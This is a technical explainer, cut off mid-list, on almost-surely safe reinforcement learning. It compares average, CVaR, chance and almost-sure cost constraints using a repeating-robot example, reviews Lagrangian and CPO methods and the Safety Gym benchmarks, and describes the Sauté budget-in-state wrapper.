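# Almost-surely safe reinforcement learning: reducing the fraction of training trajectories that violate constraints

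## Constrained reinforcement learning and what counts as a violation

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost for hazardous events and sets a limit on it. Most work applies the limit to the average cost over many runs. Almost-surely safe reinforcement learning requires each run to stay within the limit with probability one, which is what "almost surely" means in mathematics.

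How much this matters depends on what a single bad run can do. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) note that a probability of 0.99 may not be good enough when landing a plane, and that a car that keeps to its lane only on average may still cause a catastrophe. Bad runs can also be common when the average cost is within the limit. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per run. Two of their agents satisfied the constraint by the usual standard of mean cost. The plain average-constrained agent had a mean of 19.2, but 29% of its runs went over 25, and those runs averaged 48. Another variant had a mean of 24.4 and went over in 36% of runs.

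### Trajectories, costs and budgets

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, or episode, is one complete run of states and actions under a policy. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. J(π) is the expected total reward over them. Many papers discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, which keeps the sum finite when trajectories have no fixed end.

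A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost, here a non-negative number that the agent receives at each step, and a safety budget d. In the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, with a single cost, the problem is

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected total safety cost of a trajectory. This is an average-cost constraint. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, write the constraint more generally, as a condition on some statistic of the budget left over at the end of a trajectory. If the statistic is the mean, the formula above comes back. If the leftover must be non-negative with probability one, the result is the almost-sure constraint:

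P(total safety cost of a trajectory ≤ d) = 1.

A trajectory violates the constraint if its total safety cost exceeds the budget d. Unless d is zero, a trajectory can therefore incur some cost without violating the constraint. For example, a robot that brushes against a hazard uses part of its budget, but it violates the constraint only if its total cost exceeds d.

Constrained reinforcement learning gives safety its own budget because, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nobody can work out in advance which fixed penalty on the reward corresponds to a given safety requirement. A budget states the requirement directly, and the algorithm finds the penalty weight. Achiam and colleagues had already run into the problem of choosing a penalty with a simulated four-legged robot, which earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred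 cost for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ignored the boundary and accumulated cost, while with a weight of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

This example is adapted from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021). A robot can either repeat a job, which earns 1 reward and incurs 1 safety cost, or end the episode, which earns no reward and incurs no cost. The budget is d = 5. If every trajectory must stay within budget, the best the robot can do is repeat the job five times and then stop, for a reward of 5. A sixth repetition would earn more reward but violate the constraint. When to stop depends on how much cost the robot has already incurred, so some methods give the policy the remaining budget as an extra input, called the safety state.

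### Enforcing a limit on the average

Most of the algorithms in this area start from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between two stages. First the current policy acts in the environment for a set number of steps, and the algorithm estimates an advantage A for each action taken, meaning how much better that action was than the policy's usual behavior in the same state. Then the algorithm makes several passes over this batch of data and raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

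min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip holds r between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely than before, raising it further brings no gain, so the policy has little incentive to move far in one update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the update. Nothing in the formula refers to cost, though. In the example above, plain PPO would train the robot to go on repeating the job for as long as it could.

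PPO-Lagrangian adds the constraint through a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier. The policy now maximizes J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), while λ itself moves after each batch:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + K·(J_C(πₖ) − d)).

Here πₖ is the policy at update k and K is a learning rate. If the average cost is over budget, λ rises and cost weighs more heavily. If it is under budget, λ falls, though never below zero.

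Because the estimate of J_C(πₖ) comes from trajectories the agent has already run, λ can rise only after the excess cost has occurred, and then only in increments. Suppose PPO has trained the robot to repeat the job with probability 0.9 at each decision. The robot averages nine repetitions per trajectory, and 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its trajectories exceed five. With K = 0.05 and λ at zero, the first update raises λ by 0.05 × (9 − 5) = 0.2. Each repetition is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is still better than stopping, so PPO pushes the policy further toward repetition. If the average stayed at nine, λ would need five updates to reach 1, where repeating is no better than stopping, and more than half of the trajectories in each of those five batches would violate the constraint. λ also keeps rising while the average exceeds five, so it tends to overshoot. Costs then drop well below the budget,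 λ falls, and the cycle can start again.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed such swings, either oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the benchmark environments they tested. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments with the four-legged robot, a multiplier method roughly satisfied the constraint until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost spiked before the multiplier had adjusted. Starting with a very large multiplier kept a simpler robot within the limit but substantially reduced the reward.

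Stooke and colleagues' remedy borrows from control engineering. The plain update amounts to integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated sum of past errors. Their method, PID-Lagrangian, adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and D is the increase in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D are tuning constants, and with K_P = K_D = 0 the method reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method. The proportional term responds to an excess immediately and damps the swings. The derivative term can raise λ while the average is still under budget but climbing, and it removed the overshoot on a task with a four-legged robot. However, PID-Lagrangian still measures an average over trajectories already run, some of which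 may have gone over budget. In the environments of the *Sauté RL* paper, Sootla and colleagues found that PID-Lagrangian made training more stable, but its end performance was similar to that of an ordinary Lagrangian method.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, estimates a new policy's cost before adopting it. At each iteration, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose predicted average cost is at most d and which lies within a small distance δ of the old policy. The distance is limited because predictions from the old policy's data are reliable only for nearby policies. CPO recomputes its multiplier at each iteration, so the multiplier does not accumulate over time. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit and no allowed step would bring it back within the limit, CPO takes a step chosen solely to reduce cost.

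The theory behind CPO bounds how far a new policy can overshoot:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C measures the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor multiplying ε_C is about 1,400, whereas the discounted total cost of a trajectory cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. The experimental evidence is mixed too. CPO held costs close to the limit in Achiam and colleagues' own tests, and did so more steadily than a multiplier method with equivalent policy updates. On the larger set of tasks that Ray and colleagues assembled two years later, it did poorly by comparison with the Lagrangian methods, a result they called surprising. It remains in use as a starting point: *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the same update.

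CPO guarantees that the mean cost of each intermediate policy nearly satisfies the constraint. Single trajectories can still exceed d, as they can with both Lagrangian methods.

### The final policy and the training run

"Safe reinforcement learning" can refer to whether the trained policy is safe or to how many trajectories violate the constraint during training.

A policy is almost surely safe if the trajectories it generates violate the constraints with probability zero. The violation fraction is the number of violating trajectories divided by the total number of trajectories over a stated part of training or evaluation. It can also be measured for the final policy, where a sample without violations is evidence that the policy is almost surely safe, but no finite sample can prove it.

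The fraction of training trajectories that violate the constraint doesn't determine whether the final policy is almost surely safe, or vice versa. The robot might violate the constraint in 3,000 of 10,000 training trajectories and end with a policy that repeats the job exactly five times. That policy is almost surely safe, even though the violation fraction of its training is 30%. Or the robot might go through training without a violation because it hardly ever repeats the job, until the last update leaves it with a policy that violates the constraint in one trajectory out of twenty.

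Castellano and colleagues object that the usual average-based methods typically guarantee a feasible policy only in the limit, after a possibly unbounded number of violations. But methods that aim for almost-sure safety can also violate constraints during training, and *Sauté RL* lists this among its limitations. Without a model of the environment, an agent that doesn't know at first which actions are unsafe finds out by taking them. In their paper on safe exploration, Sootla and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to avoid all violations in this setting and aim to reduce their number. Methods with stronger guarantees generally require prior knowledge, such as a partial model of the environment or an initial policy already known to be safe.

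How much violations during training matter depends on where training takes place. In a simulator, a trajectory that violates a constraint usually harms nobody, so the final policy is what matters. Ray and colleagues expect training to move into the real world for problems that are hard to simulate, such as interacting with people. There, each violation during training has real consequences, even if only wear on a robot's joints.

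### Safety Gym and its successor

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of 18 simulated benchmark environments that Ray and colleagues describe. A robot moves about an open floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is a simple point, a car, or Doggo, a four-legged machine with twelve joints. Hazards are scattered across the floor, often on the direct route, and contact with them incurs cost without necessarily slowing the robot. The robot senses its surroundings only coarsely, through simulated lidar. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random between episodes, so the agent cannot memorize a safe path.

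Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward, whether that policy satisfies the constraint, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate covers training, but it does not show how many trajectories exceeded the cost budget.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, Peking University, 2023) is the successor. It has the same kind of navigation tasks and adds tasks in which a robot incurs cost for moving too fast. Its usual budget is 25, which allows 25 steps in contact with a hazard out of 1,000 if each such step costs 1. The budget applies to the mean cost per trajectory. Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe the procedure as first checking that a method's expected cost is below 25 and then comparing rewards. The share of violating trajectories therefore does not affect the ranking.

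Budgets also vary between papers. Stooke and colleagues used limits from 25 for the point robot to 200 for Doggo, and *Sauté RL* used 20 in its experiments with a point robot. A trajectory with a total cost of 22 violates the limit of 20 but none of the others, so a violation fraction is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

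## Why a limit on every trajectory is stricter than a limit on the average

Two papers with the same budget may still require different things of the agent. Let C be the total safety cost of a trajectory. Since C varies from one trajectory to the next, there is more than one way to require that it stay within the budget d. Four are common:

- average-cost constraint: E[C] ≤ d, where E is the expected value
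- CVaR constraint: CVaR_α(C) ≤ d
- chance constraint: P(C > d) ≤ δ
- almost-sure constraint: P(C ≤ d) = 1

The chance constraint has two settings, the budget d and an allowed violation probability δ, such as 1%. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses this form.

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the mean cost of the worst trajectories. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, build it on a simpler quantity, the value at risk, which is the smallest cost z for which P(C ≤ z) ≥ α. With α = 0.99, at least 99% of trajectories cost no more than the value at risk. The CVaR is then

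CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

The minimum occurs when ν equals the value at risk, and it equals the mean cost of the worst 1 − α fraction of trajectories, here the worst 1%.

### How the four constraints are ordered

The almost-sure constraint implies the other three. If P(C ≤ d) = 1, the probability that C exceeds d is zero, which is within any δ. The mean of C is also at most d. In the CVaR formula, setting ν = d makes the second term zero, because C − d is never positive, so the expression equals d. CVaR is the minimum of that expression over all ν, so it is at most d.

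None of the three constraints implies the almost-sure one. The table gives five possible distributions of C. The budget is 5, the allowed violation probability is 1%, and CVaR averages C over the worst 1% of trajectories.

| Total cost of a trajectory | Mean | Mean of worst 1% | Share over 5 | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 | 10 | 50% | average |
| 1,000 in 1% of cases, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | chance |
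| 100 in 0.5% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5% | average, chance |
| 8 in 0.5% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.5% | average, chance, CVaR |
| always 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | all four |

The policy in the fourth row satisfies the average, chance and CVaR constraints, but one in 200 of its trajectories still exceeds the budget. The first two rows show that average and chance constraints do not imply each other. An average constraint allows half of the trajectories to exceed the budget if the other half have zero cost, while a chance constraint allows the few trajectories that exceed the budget to have arbitrarily high cost.

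A CVaR constraint implies both the average constraint and the chance constraint at the matching level. The mean cost of the worst 1% of trajectories is at least the overall mean, so if it is within d, the overall mean is too. It is also at least the value at risk, which must then be within d, so at least 99% of trajectories stay within budget. The third row shows that the converse is false, since the average and chance constraints both hold there but the worst 1% of trajectories have a mean cost of 50. Chow and colleagues consider a chance constraint particularly useful when failure is a well-defined event, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle. They prefer CVaR in finance because a chance constraint doesn't account for how far costs exceed the budget.

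Every policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint also satisfies the average constraint with the same budget, so the best reward under the almost-sure constraint cannot exceed the best reward under the average one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that it is usually lower. The difference depends on the task and is zero in the robot example.

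### The robot example under both constraints

Castellano and colleagues compare the average and almost-sure constraints on the task behind the repeating robot, with 1 reward and 1 cost per repetition. After each repetition the robot is back in the same state. A policy that sees only the current state therefore has to repeat the job with the same probability p every time. The number of repetitions N then follows a geometric distribution, with

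P(N ≥ k) = pᵏ and E[N] = p / (1 − p).

Since reward and cost are equal here, the best such policy has an average cost of exactly c. Setting the average cost p / (1 − p) equal to c gives p = c / (1 + c). A trajectory's cost exceeds 5 if the robot repeats the job at least six times, which has probability (c / (1 + c))⁶.

With c = 5, the probability of exceeding a cost of 5 is (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. The violating trajectories have an average cost of 11, and the worst 1% of all trajectories average about 30. One trajectory in six stops immediately and earns nothing. Lowering the average limit to c = 1 reduces the probability of exceeding 5 to 1.6%, but the average reward falls to 1. The best almost-sure policy makes five repetitions and earns 5 every time.

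In the histograms that Castellano and colleagues plot for several values of c, the almost-sure policy always incurs a damage of exactly 5, whereas damage under the average-constrained policy varies widely between trajectories. They conclude that even an optimal policy for an average constraint can perform very poorly on safety once deployed.

The average constraint doesn't require the random policy. Repeating the job exactly five times also has a mean cost of 5, so with c = 5 both policies are optimal under the average limit, although only the fixed one never violates it. The random policy is the best one only among policies that depend on the current state alone. Under average constraints, such policies can match the expected reward of any policy with memory. Under the almost-sure constraint, the only safe policy of this kind stops immediately and earns nothing, because any p above zero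 leaves some chance of six repetitions.

In a second experiment, each repetition still earns 1 reward but causes damage with a probability of only 0.6. The best almost-sure policy still repeats until the damage reaches 5 and then stops. The best average-constrained policy repeats with probability c / (0.6 + c). With c = 5, both have a mean reward of 5/0.6, or about 8.3. (Castellano and colleagues describe the almost-sure policy's rewards as tightly concentrated around 10.) The almost-sure policy never earns less than 5, because 5 units of damage require at least five repetitions. The average-constrained policy earns less than 5 in 43% of trajectories. Its damage follows the same distribution as in the first experiment, so it still exceeds 5 in a third of trajectories.

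### How low an average limit has to be

An average limit can guarantee a low violation fraction if it is far enough below the budget. Markov's inequality gives the required distance. For a non-negative cost C and any a > 0,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

Costs are never negative, so the mean of a trajectory's cost C is at least a × P(C ≥ a) for any positive a. This bound guarantees that at most 1% of trajectories exceed a budget d if the mean is at most d/100, which is 0.25 for the usual Safety-Gymnasium budget of 25 and 0.05 for a budget of 5. The robot's costs are whole numbers, so exceeding 5 means reaching 6, and a mean of at most 0.06 is enough. Without more information about the costs, no higher limit on the mean gives the same guarantee, because the mean is already 0.06 when exactly 1% of trajectories cost 6 and the rest cost 0.

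Such a guarantee can greatly reduce reward. With an average limit of 0.06, the robot earns 0.06 per trajectory instead of 5, and its actual chance of exceeding 5 is about 3 in 100 million. Markov's inequality is loose because it covers every distribution with a given mean. For the robot's geometric distribution, an average limit of about 0.87 is enough to reduce the violation fraction to 1%, but someone who knows only the mean cost cannot know that. For Moghimi and Ávila Pires's simulated car, with a mean cost of 19.2 and a budget of 25, Markov's inequality shows only that at most 77% of runs went over budget, while the actual share was 29%.

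The inequality also applies to all the trajectories of a training run taken together. If their average cost is 10 and the budget is 25, the fraction that violated the constraint could be anything from zero to 40%.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a closely related proof for robots that must stay inside a safe region. If each step outside the region has a cost of 1 and the expected total cost is at most δ, then the probability of leaving the region at all is at most δ, because it cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which equals the expected total cost. The converse is false. A robot that leaves the region in 1% of trajectories, for 100 steps each time, satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but its average cost is 1, a hundred times the limit of 0.01. Replacing the chance constraint with the limit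 on expected cost therefore excludes some policies that the chance constraint would allow, which is why Wachi and colleagues call this kind of substitution a conservative approximation.

Discounting weakens the guarantee because unsafe steps late in a trajectory add very little to the average. Mestres and colleagues derive the factor by which it weakens, which is about 2,300 for a trajectory of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. A limit meant to keep the probability of an unsafe step to 1% then guarantees nothing. Tightening the average limit by the same factor restores the guarantee but makes the policy even more cautious.

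### A budget of zero

If the budget is zero, the average and almost-sure constraints are equivalent. If the cost C is zero with probability one, its mean is zero. Conversely, suppose that E[C] = 0. By Markov's inequality, P(C ≥ a) = 0 for every positive a, including 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Any positive cost is at least as large as one of these numbers, so the event C > 0 is a countable union of events with probability zero, and therefore P(C > 0) = 0.

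The proof depends on costs being non-negative. If a trajectory could have a cost of −1, it would cancel one with a cost of 1, and the mean would be zero even though violations still occurred. The CVaR constraint is also equivalent to the other two at d = 0, because CVaR is never below the mean. The chance constraint remains weaker because it allows a fraction δ of trajectories to incur cost.

Castellano and colleagues use this equivalence to rewrite an almost-sure constraint with any budget as an average constraint. They replace the original cost with a signal that is 1 when a step takes the total cost over budget and 0 otherwise. The expected sum of this signal is zero exactly when the probability of going over budget is zero. The signal depends on how much of the budget is left, so the rewritten problem needs a running total of the cost.

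The two limits are equivalent only at exactly zero, which learning algorithms have trouble reaching. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that with an average limit close to zero, agents often either fail to improve or end up with a cost above the limit. A trajectory can have thousands of steps, and it is hard to identify which actions caused the cost.

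### Unsafe starting states behind a safe average

C often varies because trajectories start in different states, so a policy can meet a limit on the average even if all its violations come from the same starting states. The first row of the table above could describe a policy for which C is 0 from half of its starting states and 10 from the other half.

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, give an example with two equally likely situations, A and B. A mission has a cost of 1 if it breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the violation rate, which planners cap at 5%. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 and never breaks a limit in A, but does so in 10% of missions in B. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit. If the 5% cap applies to the average over both situations, the cautious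 plan is allowed in both and earns 0.8, with every violation in B. If the cap applies to each situation separately, only deferral is allowed in B, and the mean reward falls to 0.55. An almost-sure constraint would lead to the same choices. When Bagci and colleagues trained planning agents in a wargame simulator, they found that an agent with an average constraint could stay within the allowed rate overall and still violate limits at almost four times that rate in one scenario.

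Sootla and colleagues saw a similar trade between starting positions with a simulated double pendulum. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with emergency braking. A car that can slow by at most 5 m/s² needs 40 meters to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts 30 meters from an obstacle, it will crash whatever the policy does. If it starts 50 meters away, it can stop in time, but a policy may crash it anyway and still satisfy a limit on the average over all starting states. They therefore apply the cost limit separately to every starting state from which some policy can satisfy it. They prove that, if every starting state is of this kind, a policy that satisfies all the separate limits also satisfies the limit on the overall average, but the reverse need not hold. Each separate limit still applies to an average over the trajectories from one state, so individual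 trajectories can exceed it.

The almost-sure constraint leaves no room for such trades. With finitely many starting states s, the probability of a violation is

P(C > d) = Σ P(s) × P(C > d | s).

No term in the sum is negative, so the total can be zero only if every term is zero. The policy must therefore be safe from every starting state with positive probability. A single starting state like the car's 30 meters makes the constraint impossible to satisfy.

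*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that a policy can also meet an expected budget while behaving unacceptably after certain histories, for instance because low early costs offset high later ones. An almost-sure limit on the total helps only partly, because it caps the sum of the later costs but does not stop them from occurring close together. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, objects to expected budgets because they permit short bursts of unsafe behavior. An almost-surely safe robot with a budget of 5 could also incur all 5 units of cost in five consecutive steps. If even one unsafe step is too many, as when exceeding a pressure limit may cause an explosion (an example from *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025)), the constraint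 has to apply to each step, or the budget has to be zero.

### What "almost surely" leaves out

An event happens "almost surely" if its probability is one, even if exceptions are conceivable. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin after each job and stops at the first head. It could conceivably toss tails forever, but the probability of that is zero, so the robot almost surely stops. An almost-sure constraint allows violations only if their total probability is also exactly zero, rather than just very small.

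To compute the smallest budget that makes an action safe, Castellano and colleagues take the worst next state among all those with a positive probability. The result is the same whether that state has a probability of 60% or one in a billion. This is also why the robot's best policy stays the same when damage occurs with probability 0.6 instead of 1. Once the budget is used up, another repetition is ruled out because it might cause damage.

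Rare transitions can take a long time to appear in training. Castellano and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of times the agent must try each action in each state grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the smallest positive probability of any transition. If a transition happens once in a million tries, the agent needs millions of tries to be confident of having seen it. The probabilities also refer to a particular environment, so a policy that is almost surely safe in a simulator without pedestrians may be unsafe on a street that has them.

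### When an average limit is enough

The average is the right quantity to limit when harm adds up across trajectories and it doesn't matter which trajectory causes it. Zhang and colleagues consider a limit on the average suitable for total energy consumption and the overuse of resources, but regard limits at every step as indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage. Wear also adds up across trajectories. Suppose each repetition of the robot's job wears down a joint slightly, and the owner has planned for 50,000 repetitions over 10,000 trajectories. Under the random policy with an average of 5, a third of trajectories go over 5, but the total over all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only about 550, or 1.1% of the planned amount, so the owner would gain very little from limiting each trajectory.

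*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) states that, in practice, small constraint violations are often acceptable in return for a large gain in reward. An almost-sure constraint, however, treats a total of 5.1 against a budget of 5 as a failure, just like a total of 500. Sootla and colleagues, who argue for the almost-sure constraint, acknowledge that it can be too restrictive in some applications.

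The average constraint is probably also popular because it is easier to work with. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and train on the result. The probability that a total exceeds d cannot be split by step like this. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that this kind of difficulty may be why researchers normally use cumulative cost constraints, which it considers often unsuitable for safety-critical tasks. Wachi and colleagues' overview of algorithms lists more than twenty for the average constraint and two for the almost-sure constraint on total cost, both by Sootla and colleagues.

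Whether fuel use, like wear, can be limited on average depends on where the agent can refuel. A delivery company that pays for fuel by the month can offset a long trip with a short one. An electric car with no charger on its route has to complete each trip on the charge it starts with, however low its average use on past trips.

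## Putting the remaining budget into the state: the Sauté method

An agent under an almost-sure constraint needs to know how much of its safety budget remains, because it can reach the same situation with different amounts left. Similarly, an electric car can reach the same junction with a nearly full or nearly empty battery, and the driver needs to know which before deciding on a detour. Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), introduced by Sootla and colleagues in 2022, gives the policy the remaining budget as an extra input and replaces the reward with a penalty once the agent exceeds the budget. A standard algorithm such as PPO can then train on the modified task without handling a constraint.

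### Why the policy needs to know what it has spent

Without this input, the repeating robot's only safe policy is to stop immediately and earn nothing, while a policy with memory can earn 5. Castellano and colleagues call a class of policies adequate if, for every safe policy that uses the full history, the class contains a safe policy with the same expected reward. They prove that policies that see only the current state are not adequate for almost-sure constraints.

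The full history would give the policy enough information, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with trajectory length. Castellano and colleagues prove that, besides the current state, the policy needs only the remaining budget. A history of remaining budgets contains the same information as a history of costs, because each can be computed from the other. Each policy for the original problem therefore has a counterpart in the enlarged problem with the same expected reward and the same probability of a violation. Since the almost-sure constraint amounts to an average constraint in the enlarged problem, a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining budget can match any policy with memory.

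They also describe all the safe policies of this kind. Each action in each state has a smallest budget that makes it safe, and the safe policies are those that never take an action that needs more than the remaining budget. In the robot example, repeating needs a budget of 1 and stopping needs 0, so a safe policy never repeats with an empty budget.

Sootla and colleagues give a spatial example in their paper on safe exploration. A robot has to cross a hazardous area to reach its goal, and two routes through the area intersect. Either route is within budget from start to finish, but a robot that switches routes at the intersection can go over. Suppose the budget is 5 units, the first route uses 4 before the intersection and 1 after it, and the second uses 1 before and 4 after. If the second route is the faster way from the intersection to the goal, the robot should take it when it has 4 units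 left but not when it has 1. A policy based only on the robot's position cannot distinguish these cases.

Adding the budget to the state does not by itself make an agent safe. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires did this for their average-constrained car agent, 33% of runs exceeded the budget of 25, compared with 29% before. The share fell to 0.7% when they also replaced the limit on the mean cost with a limit on the expected excess over the budget, but the mean reward fell from 36.8 to 30.1.

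The extra input can still help an agent meet an average limit. Sootla and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian with default settings had trouble converging on a pendulum task, but when the state included the remaining budget, its mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. They suggest this is because the costs were sparse. Without the extra input, the agent gets information about a violation only after the episode, whereas with it the agent can tell at every step how close it is to a violation.

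### Deriving the safety state

Let cₜ be the safety cost at step t and γ_s the discount factor for safety costs. After step t, the remaining budget is

wₜ = d − (c₀ + γ_s·c₁ + … + γ_sᵗ·cₜ).

To update w, the agent would need to know the time, because the cost at step t has the weight γ_sᵗ. Sootla and colleagues remove this dependence by dividing by the weight. They define the safety state as zₜ = wₜ₋₁ / γ_sᵗ, starting from z₀ = d. Substituting the definition of w gives

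zₜ₊₁ = (wₜ₋₁ − γ_sᵗ·cₜ) / γ_sᵗ⁺¹ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_s.

The new value of z depends only on its old value and the current cost, so the original state and z together form the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. Dividing by a positive number does not change the sign, so z is negative exactly when the agent has overspent.

Without discounting, γ_s is 1 and each cost is subtracted from z. With γ_s = 0.9, a budget of 5 and a cost of 1, the next value is 4/0.9, or about 4.4. The unspent budget grows because later costs count for less. Over 1,000 steps with γ_s = 0.99, it grows by a factor of about 23,000, so an agent that starts with a budget of 25 and incurs no cost ends with about 580,000.

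Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that their agent did much worse with a discounted budget than with an undiscounted one. They attribute this partly to the wide range of values the agent has to learn to handle, and partly to benchmarks limiting the undiscounted cost. Sootla and colleagues set γ_s to 1 in all their Sauté experiments.

The almost-sure constraint applies to the total cost at the end of a trajectory, but Sauté checks at every step that the remaining budget z is non-negative. The two conditions are equivalent because costs are never negative, so once the total exceeds the budget, it stays above it. If costs could be negative, the equivalence would fail. For example, with a budget of 5, a trajectory with costs of 6 and then −2 ends within budget at a total of 4, although z was −1 after the first step.

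Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to 2005 work in control theory by Daryin and Kurzhanski, who studied systems with a limit on the total energy of the control signal. Daryin and Kurzhanski added a state that starts at the energy limit and falls as the controller uses energy, so the limit becomes a condition on the final value of that state. They assumed that the system's equations were known, while a reinforcement learning agent has to learn from experience.

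In research on risk, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) use a similar quantity in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, with the same update except that rewards are added instead of costs subtracted. They call it "stock" and credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it in 2011 to optimize CVaR. Chow and colleagues' method for CVaR constraints also has a state with this update, but that state starts at the variable ν from the CVaR formula, which the algorithm has to find. In Sauté the state starts at the budget itself, so a user can change the budget by changing one input.

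### Changing the environment instead of the algorithm

With z in the state, the constraint can be moved into the reward. In the ideal version, the agent receives its usual reward r while z is at least zero and −∞ once z is negative. Algorithms cannot train with infinite values, so Sauté uses a finite penalty:

reward = r if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0.

The penalty replaces the usual reward at every step for the rest of the trajectory. Sootla and colleagues' formula tests z at the start of the step. Moghimi and Ávila Pires, in their account of the method, test it at the end, which also penalizes an agent that exceeds the budget in the last step. The example and pseudocode below follow the second version.

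Here the robot has a budget of 5 and a penalty of n = 10, and it repeats its job once too often:

| Step | z before | Action | Cost | z after | Usual reward | Sauté reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | repeat | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | repeat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | repeat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | repeat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | repeat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | repeat | 1 | −1 | 1 | −10 |
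| 7 | −1 | stop | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The trajectory earns 6 under the usual reward but −15 under the Sauté reward. If the robot had stopped at step 6, it would have earned 5 under both. The best policy is now to repeat while z is at least 1 and then stop. PPO can learn this because z is one of the policy's inputs.

Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the learning algorithm. In simplified form:

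```
reset():
    s = env.reset()
    z = 1
    return (s, z)

step(action):
    s, reward, cost, done = env.step(action)
    z = (z - cost / d) / gamma_s
    if z < 0:
        reward = -n
    return (s, z), reward, done
```

The wrapper divides costs by the budget d so that z starts at 1 for any nonzero budget. A budget of zero needs the original form of the update. Sootla and colleagues applied the wrapper to three algorithms that learn without a model of the environment: PPO, its predecessor trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data. They also applied it to MBPO and PETS, which learn a model of the environment. MBPO uses the model to train a policy, and PETS uses it to plan each action.

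### What the theorems guarantee

Sootla and colleagues prove three theorems about the method. They minimize a task cost instead of maximizing a reward, so their penalty is a cost of n.

For tasks without randomness, the constrained problem, its Lagrangian form and the problem with an infinite penalty have the same optimal policies (Theorem 1).

Theorem 2 covers random environments and makes three assumptions:

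- The task costs, including the penalty, are bounded, measurable, non-negative and lower semi-continuous. The last condition means that where the cost jumps, it takes the lower value. At z = 0 this holds if n is at least as large as any ordinary task cost.
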